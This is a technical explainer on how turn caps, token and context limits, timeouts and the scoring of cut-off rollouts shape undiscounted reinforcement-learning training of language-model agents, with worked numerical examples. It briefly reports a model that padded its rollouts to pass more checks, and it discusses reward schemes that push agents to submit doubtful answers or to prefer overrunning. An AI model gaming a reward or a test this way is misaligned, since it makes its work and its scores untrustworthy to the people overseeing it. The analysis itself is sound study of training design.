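# Token budgets, turn limits and truncation penalties as the time cost in undiscounted language-model training

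## What makes time costly when training uses no discount?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. They later train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

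One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, or trajectory. On a mathematics problem, a rollout is a single text ending in an answer. On a coding task, the model issues a command, a computer runs it and returns the output, and this repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually ends the attempt, for example when a player wins the game or a robot falls over. A language model mostly ends its own rollouts by producing a special end marker. Training can therefore make rollouts longer or shorter, so it matters whether the scoring favors finishing early.

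### The return at γ = 1

In the usual set-up the score arrives once, after the last token. This terminal reward R might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every earlier step earns nothing. The return from a given step is the reward still to come from that point on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies that reward once for each step of delay. Number the tokens of a rollout from 1 to T, put the reward on token T, and the return from token t is

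G_t = γ^(T−t) · R

Every power of 1 is 1, so at γ = 1 the return at every token equals the reward R, regardless of the response's length. A correct answer scores 1 whether it took 200 tokens or 20,000. With even a very mild discount of γ = 0.9999, the return from the first token is about 0.98 for the shorter answer and about 0.14 for the longer one.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a June 2026 survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, reports that "nearly all LLM training frameworks set γ = 1", meaning no discount, and that researchers rarely try other values. They leave out the discount because its purpose is to keep the sum of rewards finite when a task could go on forever, and a language-model rollout always ends. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent model that learned to operate a computer through a text terminal. Its training used γ = 1 and put the whole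 score on the final token, even though the longest rollouts had more than 300 tool calls.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted return is the probability of a correct answer within H tokens, where H is the longest rollout the trainer allows. Speed affects this return only through the limit H. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) explain this interpretation of the return in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* before they train with a discount.

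### Four attempts at one problem

Trainers usually compare the reward with a baseline, so that an update strengthens attempts that did better than expected and weakens those that did worse. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the best-known way of doing this without a second network. The trainer samples a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the attempt receives this same advantage.

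In a made-up group of four attempts, A succeeds in 200 tokens, B succeeds after 20,000, and C and D fail. The undiscounted rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 under the formula stated in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of attempts. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with each reward multiplied by 0.9999 for every token after the first.

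| Attempt | Tokens | Result | Reward, γ = 1 | Advantage, γ = 1 | Reward, γ = 0.9999 | Advantage, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | correct | 1 | +1 | 0.98 | +1.72 |
| B | 20,000 | correct | 1 | +1 | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| C | 3,000 | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.68 |
| D | 12,000 | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.68 |

Without a discount, A and B get identical credit. With one, B's advantage falls below zero, and the update makes a correct solution less likely because a faster one was in the same group. The gap in length is extreme here, but smaller gaps also affect the update, because each attempt is scored relative to the others in its group. If all four attempts succeed at γ = 1, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, as *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out. Four correct answers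 of very different lengths therefore don't change how long the model's answers tend to be.

Length does affect the update through the way the loss is averaged. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts, so a token in B carries a hundredth of the weight of a token in A. *DAPO* reports that this penalized long, rambling outputs too little and that responses grew, so it averages over all tokens instead. The choice of average changes each token's weight in the update but not the reward for a slow success. Other terms in the objective can also penalize each token, such as the penalty for departing from a reference model, which *DeepSeekMath* includes and *DAPO* drops.

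### Four limits, four clocks

What remains is H, and in practice H is several limits at once.

An output-token limit counts only what the model writes. It was 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* and 20,480 in *DAPO* a year later. A context window counts all of the model's input when it produces the next token, including the prompt, its own earlier text and tool output. The training run for T1 used a context of 84,000 tokens. Trainers keep tool output out of the loss because the model did not write it, but it still fills the window. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a training system from Alibaba, also keeps tool results in the record as context and never uses them as training targets.

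A turn cap counts actions, whatever their size, while a wall-clock timeout counts seconds, including those the model spends waiting for a compiler or a busy server. The timeout is the only limit that can end a rollout for reasons unrelated to what the model did. Wang and colleagues warn that if the training system cannot answer a request in time, the agent may stall or time out, changing the result of the task.

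An agent usually works under several of these limits at once. For the evaluation of T1, Yang, Shi and colleagues allowed 60 turns, 3,600 seconds and a context window of 96,000 tokens. Suppose an agent under those settings runs a test suite with a 60-token command and gets back a 5,000-token log after four minutes. The step has used 1.7% of the turns, 5.3% of the context and 6.7% of the time. Only the 60 tokens of the command would count toward an output-token limit. The same action can therefore use a large or small share of the agent's budget, depending on which limit the agent will reach first, and the model's designers may not know in advance which that is.

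The context window is also a looser limit than it seems. Many agents now run inside a harness (the program that passes commands and results back and forth) that summarises the history when the window fills and continues from the summary. The T1 evaluation did this. Wang and colleagues describe rollouts that process around a million tokens across all their model calls, more than any single call could hold. For agents like these, the timeout is often what ends the rollout. When they trained a 122-billion-parameter model to build whole code repositories from written specifications, the average rollout lasted 1.93 hours and 6.25% of rollouts hit the harness's time limit. A much larger model timed out more often on the same kind of task, even though they had extended its time limit.

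### Why trainers keep the limits

Memory is the most direct reason that time is costly. To avoid rereading the whole text for every new token, a model stores intermediate results for each token so far in a KV cache, which grows with the text. *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling agent rollouts, describes requests that start small and grow to tens of gigabytes, at which point the system has to shrink the batch or evict a request and compute its cache again.

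Generating rollouts also takes computing time. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model on software-repair tasks in which rollouts took 81.8% of the total training time, although they had four times as many processors as the parameter updates. Yang, Shi and colleagues put one batch of their terminal rollouts at hundreds of sandbox-hours, a sandbox being the isolated computer on which each attempt runs.

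Stragglers make this worse because a synchronous system cannot start the update until the last rollout has finished, and rollout lengths have a long tail. *Heddle* (2026) measured a coding-agent workload in which the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. GRPO adds a similar delay because it needs the rewards of the whole group to compute an advantage. In the Alibaba runs, one slow attempt could hold up fifteen finished ones.

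Some systems cancel slow attempts. The T1 trainer starts more attempts than it needs, keeps those that finish first and cancels the rest. *TAILROLL* (2026) describes a gentler rule, which can end a late attempt only after at least three others in its group have finished. The partial text is left out of the loss. On competition mathematics this cut rollout time by 18.9–25.0% with no loss of measured reward, though the test covered only 40 training steps and one random seed. Such rules add a further time limit, which varies with how quickly the other attempts finish. A cancelled attempt earns nothing even if it would have succeeded, and slower attempts are more likely to be cancelled.

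Setting γ = 1 gives another reason to want a limit. The T1 reward is the number of the task's checks that pass, divided by 20, so one more passing check is worth 0.05 whether it comes on turn 10 or turn 200. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang, Shi and colleagues saw turn counts grow out of control as the model prolonged its rollouts to pass more checks. They did not see the same runaway growth in the 122-billion-parameter run. Still, one should expect longer rollouts when extra time carries no penalty and can only add reward.

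### Setup steps

Some of that extra time goes to useful setup rather than padding. A setup step earns no reward itself but makes later success more likely or faster. Suppose a problem asks how many ways there are to cover a strip 2 squares wide and 30 long with dominoes. A good first step is to count the ways for shorter strips by hand, which gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 for lengths 1 to 5. A checker that grades only the final answer gives no credit for these counts. But they reveal the rule that each count is the sum of the two before it, which reduces the rest of the problem to addition.

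In coding, the equivalent might be a search through a project's history. An agent has to fix a bug introduced by one of the last 256 changes. It can guess at a fix immediately, or it can test the middle version to see which half contains the faulty change, then repeat the process on that half. Eight rounds find the change. The T1 training tasks include work of this kind, with hundreds of changes to search before the repair begins. If each round uses as much of each budget as the test run above, the search takes 13% of the agent's 60 turns, 42% of its context window and 53% of its hour before it starts on the fix.

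With γ = 1 and no token or turn limit, undiscounted training should favour this search if it raises the chance of a correct repair at all. In a successful rollout, the tokens that ran the search get the same positive advantage as the tokens that fixed the bug. With a limit, each step spent searching also loses some expected reward, because it leaves less room to finish the work. The size of that loss depends partly on whether the trainer scores cut-off rollouts as failures, ignores them or grades the unfinished work.

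How the reward falls with time matters as much as how far it falls. A discount reduces the final reward by a small, fixed fraction for every round of the search, however much time is left. A limit might have a similar effect, so that training weakens the habit of preparing even on tasks with hours to spare. Or it might leave the reward unchanged until the repair no longer fits within the limit, then remove all of it.

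## How does a hard limit price a slow setup step, compared with a discount?

Suppose the cap is 60 turns and, in a single attempt, the repair takes 45 turns once the agent has found the faulty change. The agent can search for up to 15 turns without losing any reward, but it loses all of it if it searches for 16. The length of the repair isn't known in advance, though, and another attempt at the same bug might need 30 turns or 58. Each extra turn of searching pushes a few more of these possible attempts past the cap, so the expected reward falls gradually. Training responds to this gradual decline, and how steep it is depends on how the total lengths of the possible attempts are distributed around the cap.

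### The price of one more turn

Count time in turns, and let T now stand for the turn cap. Let L be the number of turns the work itself takes, from the moment the agent starts on it to the moment it submits an answer. L varies from attempt to attempt, and F(t) is the probability that L is t or less. Assume that a finished answer is right with probability p, however long it took. A right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, including a rollout that reaches the cap. At γ = 1 the expected reward is

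p · F(T)

Now let the agent spend k turns on setup first, and for the moment assume that the setup changes nothing else. The work has only T − k turns left, so the expected reward falls to p · F(T−k). The setup has cost

p · [F(T) − F(T−k)]

The difference in brackets is the probability that the work takes more than T − k turns and at most T. So the setup ruins only the attempts that would have finished in the last k turns before the cap. Attempts that would have finished earlier still finish, and those that would have overrun anyway do so with or without the setup. With k = 1, the loss from the extra step is p times the probability that the work would have ended on the last turn.

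With a discount and no cap, work of length L has value p · γ^L at the start. Adding k turns of setup before it reduces this to p · γ^(L+k), which is γ^k times as much. Because that factor doesn't depend on L, the average over L is also multiplied by γ^k.

The factor γ^k appears only because the rollout ends when the agent finishes. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove this for games with a single reward at the end. If every episode has the same fixed length, a discount shrinks all returns by the same factor without changing the best strategy, but if an episode can end early, the discounted return favors earlier success. They also show that a γ of at least (1−ξ)^(1/H) keeps the discounted return within ξ of the true success probability, where H is the length of the longest possible episode.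 For a 60-turn episode and a tolerance of 0.05, that minimum is about 0.9991 per turn.

Dividing the reward with setup by the reward without it puts the limit on the same scale as the discount. The discount leaves a fraction γ^k of the reward, and the limit leaves F(T−k)/F(T). For a single turn the fraction is

F(T−1)/F(T)

and this is the discount factor that would cost the same for the next turn. If no attempt ever takes exactly T turns, it equals 1 and the turn is free. As the cap tightens, attempts that finish on the last permitted turn usually make up a growing share of those that finish at all, and the equivalent discount falls further below 1. A delay of k turns multiplies k of these fractions together, each with one turn less on the clock.

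### A ten-turn setup under five caps

Suppose the work is equally likely to take any number of turns from 21 to 60. The probability of finishing within t turns is then F(t) = (t−20)/40 in that range. An agent that skips setup gets a right answer in 60% of the attempts it finishes. Ten turns of setup, perhaps spent writing a test that reproduces the bug, raise this to 80% without changing the length of the later work. With a limit of T turns, the expected reward is 0.6 · F(T) without the setup and 0.8 · F(T−10) with it.

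| Turn cap | Expected reward without setup | Expected reward with setup | Finishers left after a ten-turn delay | Discount per turn with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 100% | 1 |
| 65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 87.5% | 0.987 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.972 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 67% | 0.960 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.933 |

With a cap of 70 turns, the agent can do the setup without losing any reward to the limit, and it gains the full 20 percentage points. At 60 the gain and loss cancel exactly, and at any lower cap the agent does better to skip the setup. With either a cap or a discount, the setup is worthwhile if more than 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the reward remains after the delay. For a discount this means γ^10 > 0.75, so the setup stops being worthwhile once γ falls below about 0.972 per turn.

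With a discount, however, whether the setup is worth doing does not depend on the cap. At γ = 0.99 the setup keeps 90% of its value and is worth doing even on a task that will never come near a limit. At γ = 0.95 it keeps only 60% and is never worth doing, even if the agent has a thousand turns to spare.

A turn limit can reduce or remove the advantage of a slow setup step without truncating any of the current model's rollouts. In the row for a cap of 60, an agent that skips the setup is never truncated, because its longest attempts take exactly 60 turns, yet the cap removes the whole advantage of preparing first. With a cap of 65, even the longest of these attempts leaves five turns unused, and the setup still loses half its advantage. A limit can therefore be slack for one behavior and restrictive for another, and the current model's truncation rate measures only how the limit affects what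 the model already does.

A hard limit also removes a larger share of the remaining reward as the delay grows. Under the 70-turn cap, the first ten turns of delay remove nothing, the next ten remove a quarter of the remaining reward, and the three sets of ten after that remove a third, a half and all of it. A discount of γ = 0.972 removes a quarter of the remaining reward every ten turns. A trainer could therefore choose a discount that matches a limit for one particular delay, but it would differ from the limit for others. For example, γ = 0.972 was chosen to match the 60-turn cap for a ten-turn delay. For five turns the two are almost the same, with 87% of the reward left under the discount and 87.5% under the cap, but for 40 turns the discount leaves 32% and the cap leaves nothing.

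The slope is more gradual when the lengths vary more. Suppose the work takes between 36 and 45 turns, with each length equally likely, so that the average is still 40.5. The ten-turn setup then causes no failures at a cap of 55 or more and makes finishing impossible at a cap of 45 or less, so the whole change happens within ten turns. With lengths from 21 to 60, the same change stretches from a cap of 70 down to a cap of 30. If the work always took the same time, the limit would be a sharp budget even in expectation, so a limit resembles a discount only to the extent that the agent's finishing time is unpredictable.

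### Setup that saves time

The ten-turn setup above made the answer better without making the work shorter. Other preparation saves time. An agent might write a script that runs the relevant tests and prints only the failures, so that it no longer has to read long logs. The setup then changes the distribution of lengths as well as the success rate. Write p₀ and F₀ for the agent that starts at once, and p₁ and F₁ for the agent that prepares. Preparing pays under a cap if

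p₁ · F₁(T−k) > p₀ · F₀(T)

In the same task, attempts take 21 to 60 turns and the success rate is 0.6. If the script takes ten turns to write, halves the turns needed afterwards and leaves the success rate unchanged, the longest attempt takes 10 + 30 = 40 turns. Every attempt then fits under a 40-turn cap, so the expected reward doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Under a 50-turn cap, it rises from 0.45 to 0.6.

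With a cap of 60 turns or more, the agent that writes the script and the one that doesn't both finish every time and are right 60% of the time. Undiscounted training therefore gives no incentive to write the script, even though it saves up to twenty turns. A discount would reward the saving at any cap. With γ = 0.972, writing the script raises the expected reward by 28%, from 0.198 to 0.253.

A hard limit penalizes slow preparation and rewards preparation that saves more turns than it uses, but only when the limit binds. A discount has both effects whether or not time is short.

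### A discount as a chance of being interrupted

Economists and biologists long ago put hard limits and discounts into one framework by treating a discount as the risk of losing a reward while waiting for it. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, use the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat them all, so a meal some days away is worth less to the bird than the same meal now. The hazard rate is the chance that the crows arrive in the next short interval, given that they have not come yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the bird should discount the meal at that rate.

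The same equivalence holds step by step in reinforcement learning. Suppose that the trainer uses no discount, but after every turn an outside event ends the rollout with probability 1 − γ. A reward t turns away then arrives with probability γ^t, so its expected value is the same as under a discount of γ. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, show that random interruption and discounting give every action the same value under every policy (a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions). According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a discount of 1 − 1/N matches an expected lifetime of about N steps. The γ of 0.972 at which the ten-turn setup stops being worthwhile therefore corresponds to an interruption after about 35 turns on average. This is a severe discount, since the work alone takes 40.5 turns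 on average.

A limit can be described by its survival function S(t), the probability that a rollout can still be running at turn t. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) proves that maximizing undiscounted reward over episodes of random length is equivalent to maximizing reward discounted by S(t), whatever its shape. The discount factor from one turn to the next is S(t+1)/S(t). A known cap of 60 turns has S(t) = 1 up to turn 60 and 0 afterwards. In this sense a hard limit is also a discount, with a factor of 1 at every step up to turn 60 and 0 from turn 60 to turn 61.

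Both calculations are cases of one formula based on the survival function S. Work of random length L earns p · E[S(L)], where E is the average over lengths, and k turns of setup change this to p · E[S(L+k)]. With a hard limit, S drops from 1 to 0 at T, which gives the p · F(T−k) derived above. With a discount, S(t) = γ^t, so setup multiplies the result by γ^k. Only an exponential S gives this separate factor. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, rely on a standard result that the exponential is the only memoryless survival function, meaning that the agent learns nothing about the time left from having survived so far. They show that for every other shape, the best action depends on how much time has already passed.

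*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this dependence with a small driving problem. A car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 80%, but has a 10% chance of causing a crash, which ends the episode with no reward. When the car is one place from the exit, waiting is the best action unless only one move is left. With one move left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two moves left, waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking at once.

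A discount with no deadline cannot produce that switch. For the same car, waiting is always better when γ is above 6/7 (about 0.857) and overtaking is always better when it is below, no matter how long the car has been in the queue. When Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the full problem, those that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust their choices to it. Agents without that information settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which differed between training runs.

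A limit whose position the agent does not know falls between a sudden deadline and a constant hazard. Suppose the work takes exactly 50 turns and the trainer picks the cap at random, with every value from 51 to 70 equally likely. If the agent spends ten turns on setup, it finishes at turn 60, which is within the cap in 11 cases out of 20. An eleventh setup turn lowers that to 10 out of 20. Under a fixed cap of 60, the first ten setup turns would not have stopped the agent from finishing in time, but the eleventh would have. Randomizing the cap therefore makes the chance of finishing fall gradually as setup gets longer, even when the length of the work is known. Unpredictable work has the same effect under a fixed cap.

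Real training runs contain some of this randomness already, because busy servers bring wall-clock timeouts forward and some trainers cancel the slowest attempts.

A random cap with a known maximum still differs from a constant hazard, because the risk of truncation per turn rises as the rollout goes on. In the example, the chance that the cap falls on the next turn rises from 1 in 20 at turn 51 to 1 in 19, then 1 in 18, reaching certainty at turn 70.

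Uncertainty about the hazard rate works in the opposite direction. People's short-term preferences fit a hazard that falls with delay, and Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that a constant hazard of unknown size can explain this. The longer nothing goes wrong, the more likely the hazard was low all along, so each further turn of delay should reduce a reward's value by less. Under one natural assumption about the uncertainty, the survival function is 1/(1+kt), where k is the average hazard. This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists had already fitted to the behavior of people and pigeons. With k chosen to match a γ of 0.972, the hyperbolic curve leaves 78% of a reward after ten turns and 26% after 100, while the exponential leaves 75% and 6%.

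Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's theory has trouble explaining why people often plan to do an unpleasant job on the earlier of two dates, then put it off as that date approaches. Under the theory, they should become more patient as time passes without mishap. A turn cap works in the opposite direction from Sozou's case, since each turn that passes makes the remaining ones more valuable.

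Fedus and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a single discount factor and another kind of risk. Their agent made one choice among paths, where longer paths had larger rewards and a hidden hazard, redrawn each episode, could end the journey. A hyperbolic discount matched to that hazard predicted the paths' values almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best single discount factor they tried had an error of 0.566. Tuning γ to 0.975 made the agent pick the right path, but it still misjudged the values of the others. This was a toy problem with one decision and a hazard unlike a turn cap, but using a discount of 0.972 in place of a cap of 60 similarly leads to one correct decision and gives the wrong values for longer delays.

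### How the price reaches the setup tokens

An expected loss of reward influences a model only if the training updates assign it to the tokens responsible, but group-relative training gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, nearly all language-model training uses this approach by default, taking the full outcome of the rollout as the estimate for each step. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

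Suppose a trainer samples twenty attempts at the task above under a 40-turn cap. Ten begin with the setup, and two of them succeed. The other ten start work at once, and three succeed. Both results match the expected rates. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

One of the failed attempts might have used ten turns on a sound test and thirty on a repair that needed one more command. Every token in that attempt gets −0.58, including those in the test and the good early decisions. A confident wrong answer submitted on turn 22 also gets −0.58, so the update doesn't distinguish it from an attempt that ran out of turns. The update also doesn't identify which turns the first attempt could have skipped.

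The penalty for setup appears only in the average advantage, which is −0.12 across the ten attempts with setup and +0.12 across the ten without. The update therefore makes the tokens that start the setup slightly less likely and the tokens that start work at once slightly more likely. Real groups will vary around the expected success rates. In more than one group in five, the setup attempts will have more successes by chance, and the update will make setup more likely instead. Roughly 150 attempts of each kind are needed for the gap between a 20% and a 30% success rate to reach twice its standard error. A training run samples far more attempts than that in total, but spreads them over many tasks and many kinds of setup.

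A discount makes the effect of a slow setup step easier to detect than a hard limit does. With γ = 0.99 per turn, ten turns of useless delay reduce the reward of every successful attempt by about 10%, so each success provides a little evidence against the delay. Under the 40-turn cap, the same delay turns a success into a failure in about 15% of attempts and doesn't change the reward in the others. Because this penalty is large but rare, the trainer needs more rollouts to detect it.

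Blaming every token in an attempt equally is crude, but it has an advantage over the alternative. The alternative is to train a second network to predict the reward from each point in a rollout, updating its predictions partly from its own later ones (bootstrapping). Pardo and colleagues show how this can go wrong near a limit. In a small grid world where every episode ended after three moves, an agent that learned by bootstrapping without seeing the clock headed for the nearest goal even when it was too far away to reach in time. Bootstrapping had passed the goal's value back to squares from which the goal was out of reach. Methods that use complete outcomes avoid this error because an attempt that runs out of moves earns nothing from a goal it didn't reach. Equal blame therefore gets the total penalty for slowness right, although it spreads that penalty over all the tokens of an attempt.

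### Where the derivation stops holding

The formulas treat the length of the work as a fixed distribution that the agent's behavior does not affect, which is never quite true during training. Mandal and colleagues assume that nature draws the length of an episode, and they contrast this with problems where the learner's choices decide when an episode ends. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, caution that reading a discount as a risk of termination may be inaccurate when termination depends on what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) derives corrected update formulas for stopping times that depend on the policy.

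To an agent that cannot observe the elapsed time, even a fixed limit looks like a random event whose probability depends on the agent's own behavior. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its starting position for a whole episode of T steps. The episode ends there once in T steps, so the position appears to carry a risk of 1/T per step. An agent that always moves away at once never sees an episode end there and would estimate the risk as zero.

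For language models, this means the penalty that a hard limit puts on setup changes during training. Suppose the model gets faster, and work that took 21 to 60 turns now takes 11 to 50. The ten-turn setup and the work now always fit under the 60-turn cap, so setup again gains its full 20 points. But if earlier updates under a tight effective budget have already made setup rare, few rollouts will contain it, and the trainer will have little evidence that the cap no longer penalizes it. Conversely, if a model's answers grow longer during training, a cap that was slack at the start can begin to bind, even though the cap itself is the same.

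Long attempts are often less likely to succeed than short ones, since an agent that is still working at turn 55 may be stuck. The formula with a single p also assumes that both are equally likely to succeed. Under the 60-turn cap, a ten-turn delay pushes the longest quarter of attempts past the limit. If 60% of those would have succeeded, the delay lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. If only 20% would have, it lowers the rate by 5 points, and the formula overstates the loss.

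One cap usually covers tasks of different lengths. Suppose half the tasks need at most 20 turns and the other half need 21 to 60, with the same success rates of 0.6 without setup and 0.8 with it, and a cap of 40 turns. Setup raises the success rate by 20 points on the short tasks and lowers it by 10 on the long ones. A model that cannot tell the two apart gains 5 points on average by always doing setup. A model that can tell them apart does best by doing setup only on the short tasks. This is an odd lesson, because setup is usually more useful on long tasks. Group-relative training compares attempts within each task, so the short tasks reinforce setup and the long ones discourage it. The resulting habit depends on how well the model can recognize which kind of task it faces.

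Turns are only one of several budgets, and a setup step is penalized through the chance that it pushes the attempt over at least one of them. The eight-round search through a project's history would matter little under the turn cap alone, but it takes more than half of the agent's hour. An agent can also save nine turns by putting ten commands into a single script, though the output still fills the context window and the tests take just as long to run. A penalty on turns encourages this sort of packing, while a penalty on tokens encourages brevity.

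The numbers in this example also assume that a rollout that hits the cap scores 0. If the trainer instead leaves such rollouts out of the update, an attempt that overruns because of its setup is neither reinforced nor discouraged, so the same cap penalizes setup differently.

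## What happens to a rollout that is cut off?

The examples so far gave an attempt that hits the cap a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. A trainer can choose another number. Call it c. An attempt finishes in time with probability F(T) and, if it finishes, is right with probability p, so its expected reward is

p · F(T) + c · (1 − F(T))

and k turns of setup that change nothing else cost

(p − c) · [F(T) − F(T−k)]

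The bracket is again the probability that the setup pushes the attempt past the cap. The factor in front, p − c, is what an attempt loses by running out of time instead of finishing. The lower the trainer sets c, the more a slow step reduces the expected reward, and at c = p it has no effect.

### Zero, minus one and the last-minute guess

Whether a score of −1 for an overrun is harsher than 0 depends on what a wrong answer earns. If a right answer earns 1 and wrong answers and overruns both earn −1, the scores are those of the 0-or-1 scheme, doubled and lowered by 1. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes both changes, so every advantage stays the same. If a wrong answer earns 0 and only an overrun earns −1, then for p = 0.6 the loss from an overrun rises from 0.6 to 1.6.

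Both schemes give an agent that is nearly out of time a reason to submit an answer even if it is probably wrong. If an overrun scores 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than no answer, and if an overrun scores −1, so is a guess that is certain to fail. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), who trained a coding agent at the cloud company Nebius, warn in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* that a pass-or-fail reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when the patch is unlikely to work. Their reward subtracts nothing for the first ten turns, then an amount that grows with each turn and reaches 1 at the cap. A wrong patch submitted in the first ten turns scores 0, while a failure at the cap scores −1.

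A trainer could instead set c to an estimate of the attempt's chance of success if it had more time. If the estimate is right, p − c is zero and the limit does not penalize taking longer. Group-relative training has no second network to make this estimate, so trainers who want to avoid penalizing long attempts usually do something simpler.

### Leaving the rollout out of the loss

Overlong filtering keeps the tokens of a truncated rollout out of the training loss. EasyDeL, an open-source training library, has a setting, off by default, that drops any response without an end marker from the loss. A rollout left out of the loss pushes the model neither way, as if its advantage were zero, and an attempt has zero advantage when its reward equals the group mean m. So filtering in effect sets c = m, and an overrun loses p − m.

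If an attempt has a better than average chance of success, p − m is positive, and an overrun still loses the credit the attempt would probably have earned. If its chance is worse than average, p − m is negative, and the attempt does better by never finishing.

Suppose an agent has used 38 of its 40 turns and is stuck. The group mean is 0.5, and the patch it has ready has a 10% chance of passing. If the trainer scores overruns as failures, the expected advantage is −0.4 for submitting and −0.5 for running out of turns, so the agent should submit. With filtering, the expected advantage of submitting is still −0.4, but that of running out of turns is 0. The update then discourages submitting doubtful patches but does not discourage running out of turns.

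The strength of this effect depends on whether the trainer computes the group mean before or after it discards the truncated rollouts. In a group of two right answers, one wrong answer and one overrun, the mean is 0.5 if the overrun counts as 0 and 0.67 if the trainer leaves it out. kalomaze (2026) says in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that the usual implementation computes the advantages for the whole group and then masks the truncated rollouts, but the essay quotes no code.

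The difference matters because the two orders train the model towards different goals. Let P be the share of attempts that finish and q the success rate among those that finish. The agent solves a share P · q of its tasks within the limit. Write ∇ for the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise a quantity. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation and the noise of small groups, an update that skips truncated rollouts and subtracts a mean b from the rest moves the parameters along

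P∇q + (q − b)∇P

The first part raises accuracy among finished attempts, and the rest is the pressure to finish. Scoring overruns as failures gives the same expression with b = 0, so the pressure to finish is at its full strength, q. If the trainer drops overruns before averaging, b equals q and the pressure vanishes. Training then improves accuracy on finished attempts but doesn't push the model to finish more of them, since an agent that finished one attempt in a hundred, always correctly, would get a perfect average score.

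If the trainer averages first and filters afterwards, b equals P · q and the pressure to finish is q(1 − P), which is the full pressure multiplied by the truncation rate. When 30% of attempts overrun, for example, the pressure is 30% of its full value. kalomaze counts the early averaging as a second bias on top of the masking, because the discarded attempts still affect the baseline. The early averaging does make the baseline inconsistent, but by this calculation it is also the only part of the procedure that discourages overruns in general.

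### The ten-turn setup again

In the previous section's example, ten turns of setup raised the success rate from 0.6 to 0.8. Under a 40-turn cap, half of the attempts that start work immediately finish in time, compared with a quarter of those that prepare first. Suppose the model prepares in half of its attempts. The table shows the average advantage of each approach before it is divided by the standard deviation.

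| Treatment of an attempt that hits the cap | Starts at once | Prepares first | Lead of starting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0, like a wrong answer | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Scored −1, with wrong answers at 0 | +0.18 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Filtered, mean taken over all attempts | +0.18 | +0.14 | 0.04 |
| Filtered, mean taken over finished attempts | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Scored at its chance of success with more time | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |

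Training moves toward whichever habit has the higher average advantage. Giving cut-off rollouts a penalty of −1 makes the gap in favor of not preparing three and a half times as large as it is when they count as plain failures. Filtering them out nearly closes the gap or reverses it, depending on which rollouts the mean is computed from.

Filtering out rollouts that are cut off can teach the agent to prepare first, a habit that solves 20% of tasks within 40 turns, compared with 30% without preparation. This makes the agent worse if users also stop it after 40 turns. If they allow 70 turns, it makes the agent better, because preparing then solves 80% of tasks and not preparing solves 60%. Much of the disagreement over filtering is about whether the training limit matches the limit in real use. If the trainer sets the limit to match real use, an overrun should count as a failure because the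 agent would fail in use too. If the trainer sets the limit to save memory, scoring overruns as failures teaches the agent a time cost that it won't face later.

### Why trainers filter

*DAPO* gives the standard argument that the reward on a truncated answer is noisy. A well-reasoned answer that needed another thousand tokens gets the same score as nonsense, so the score doesn't show whether the problem was quality or length.

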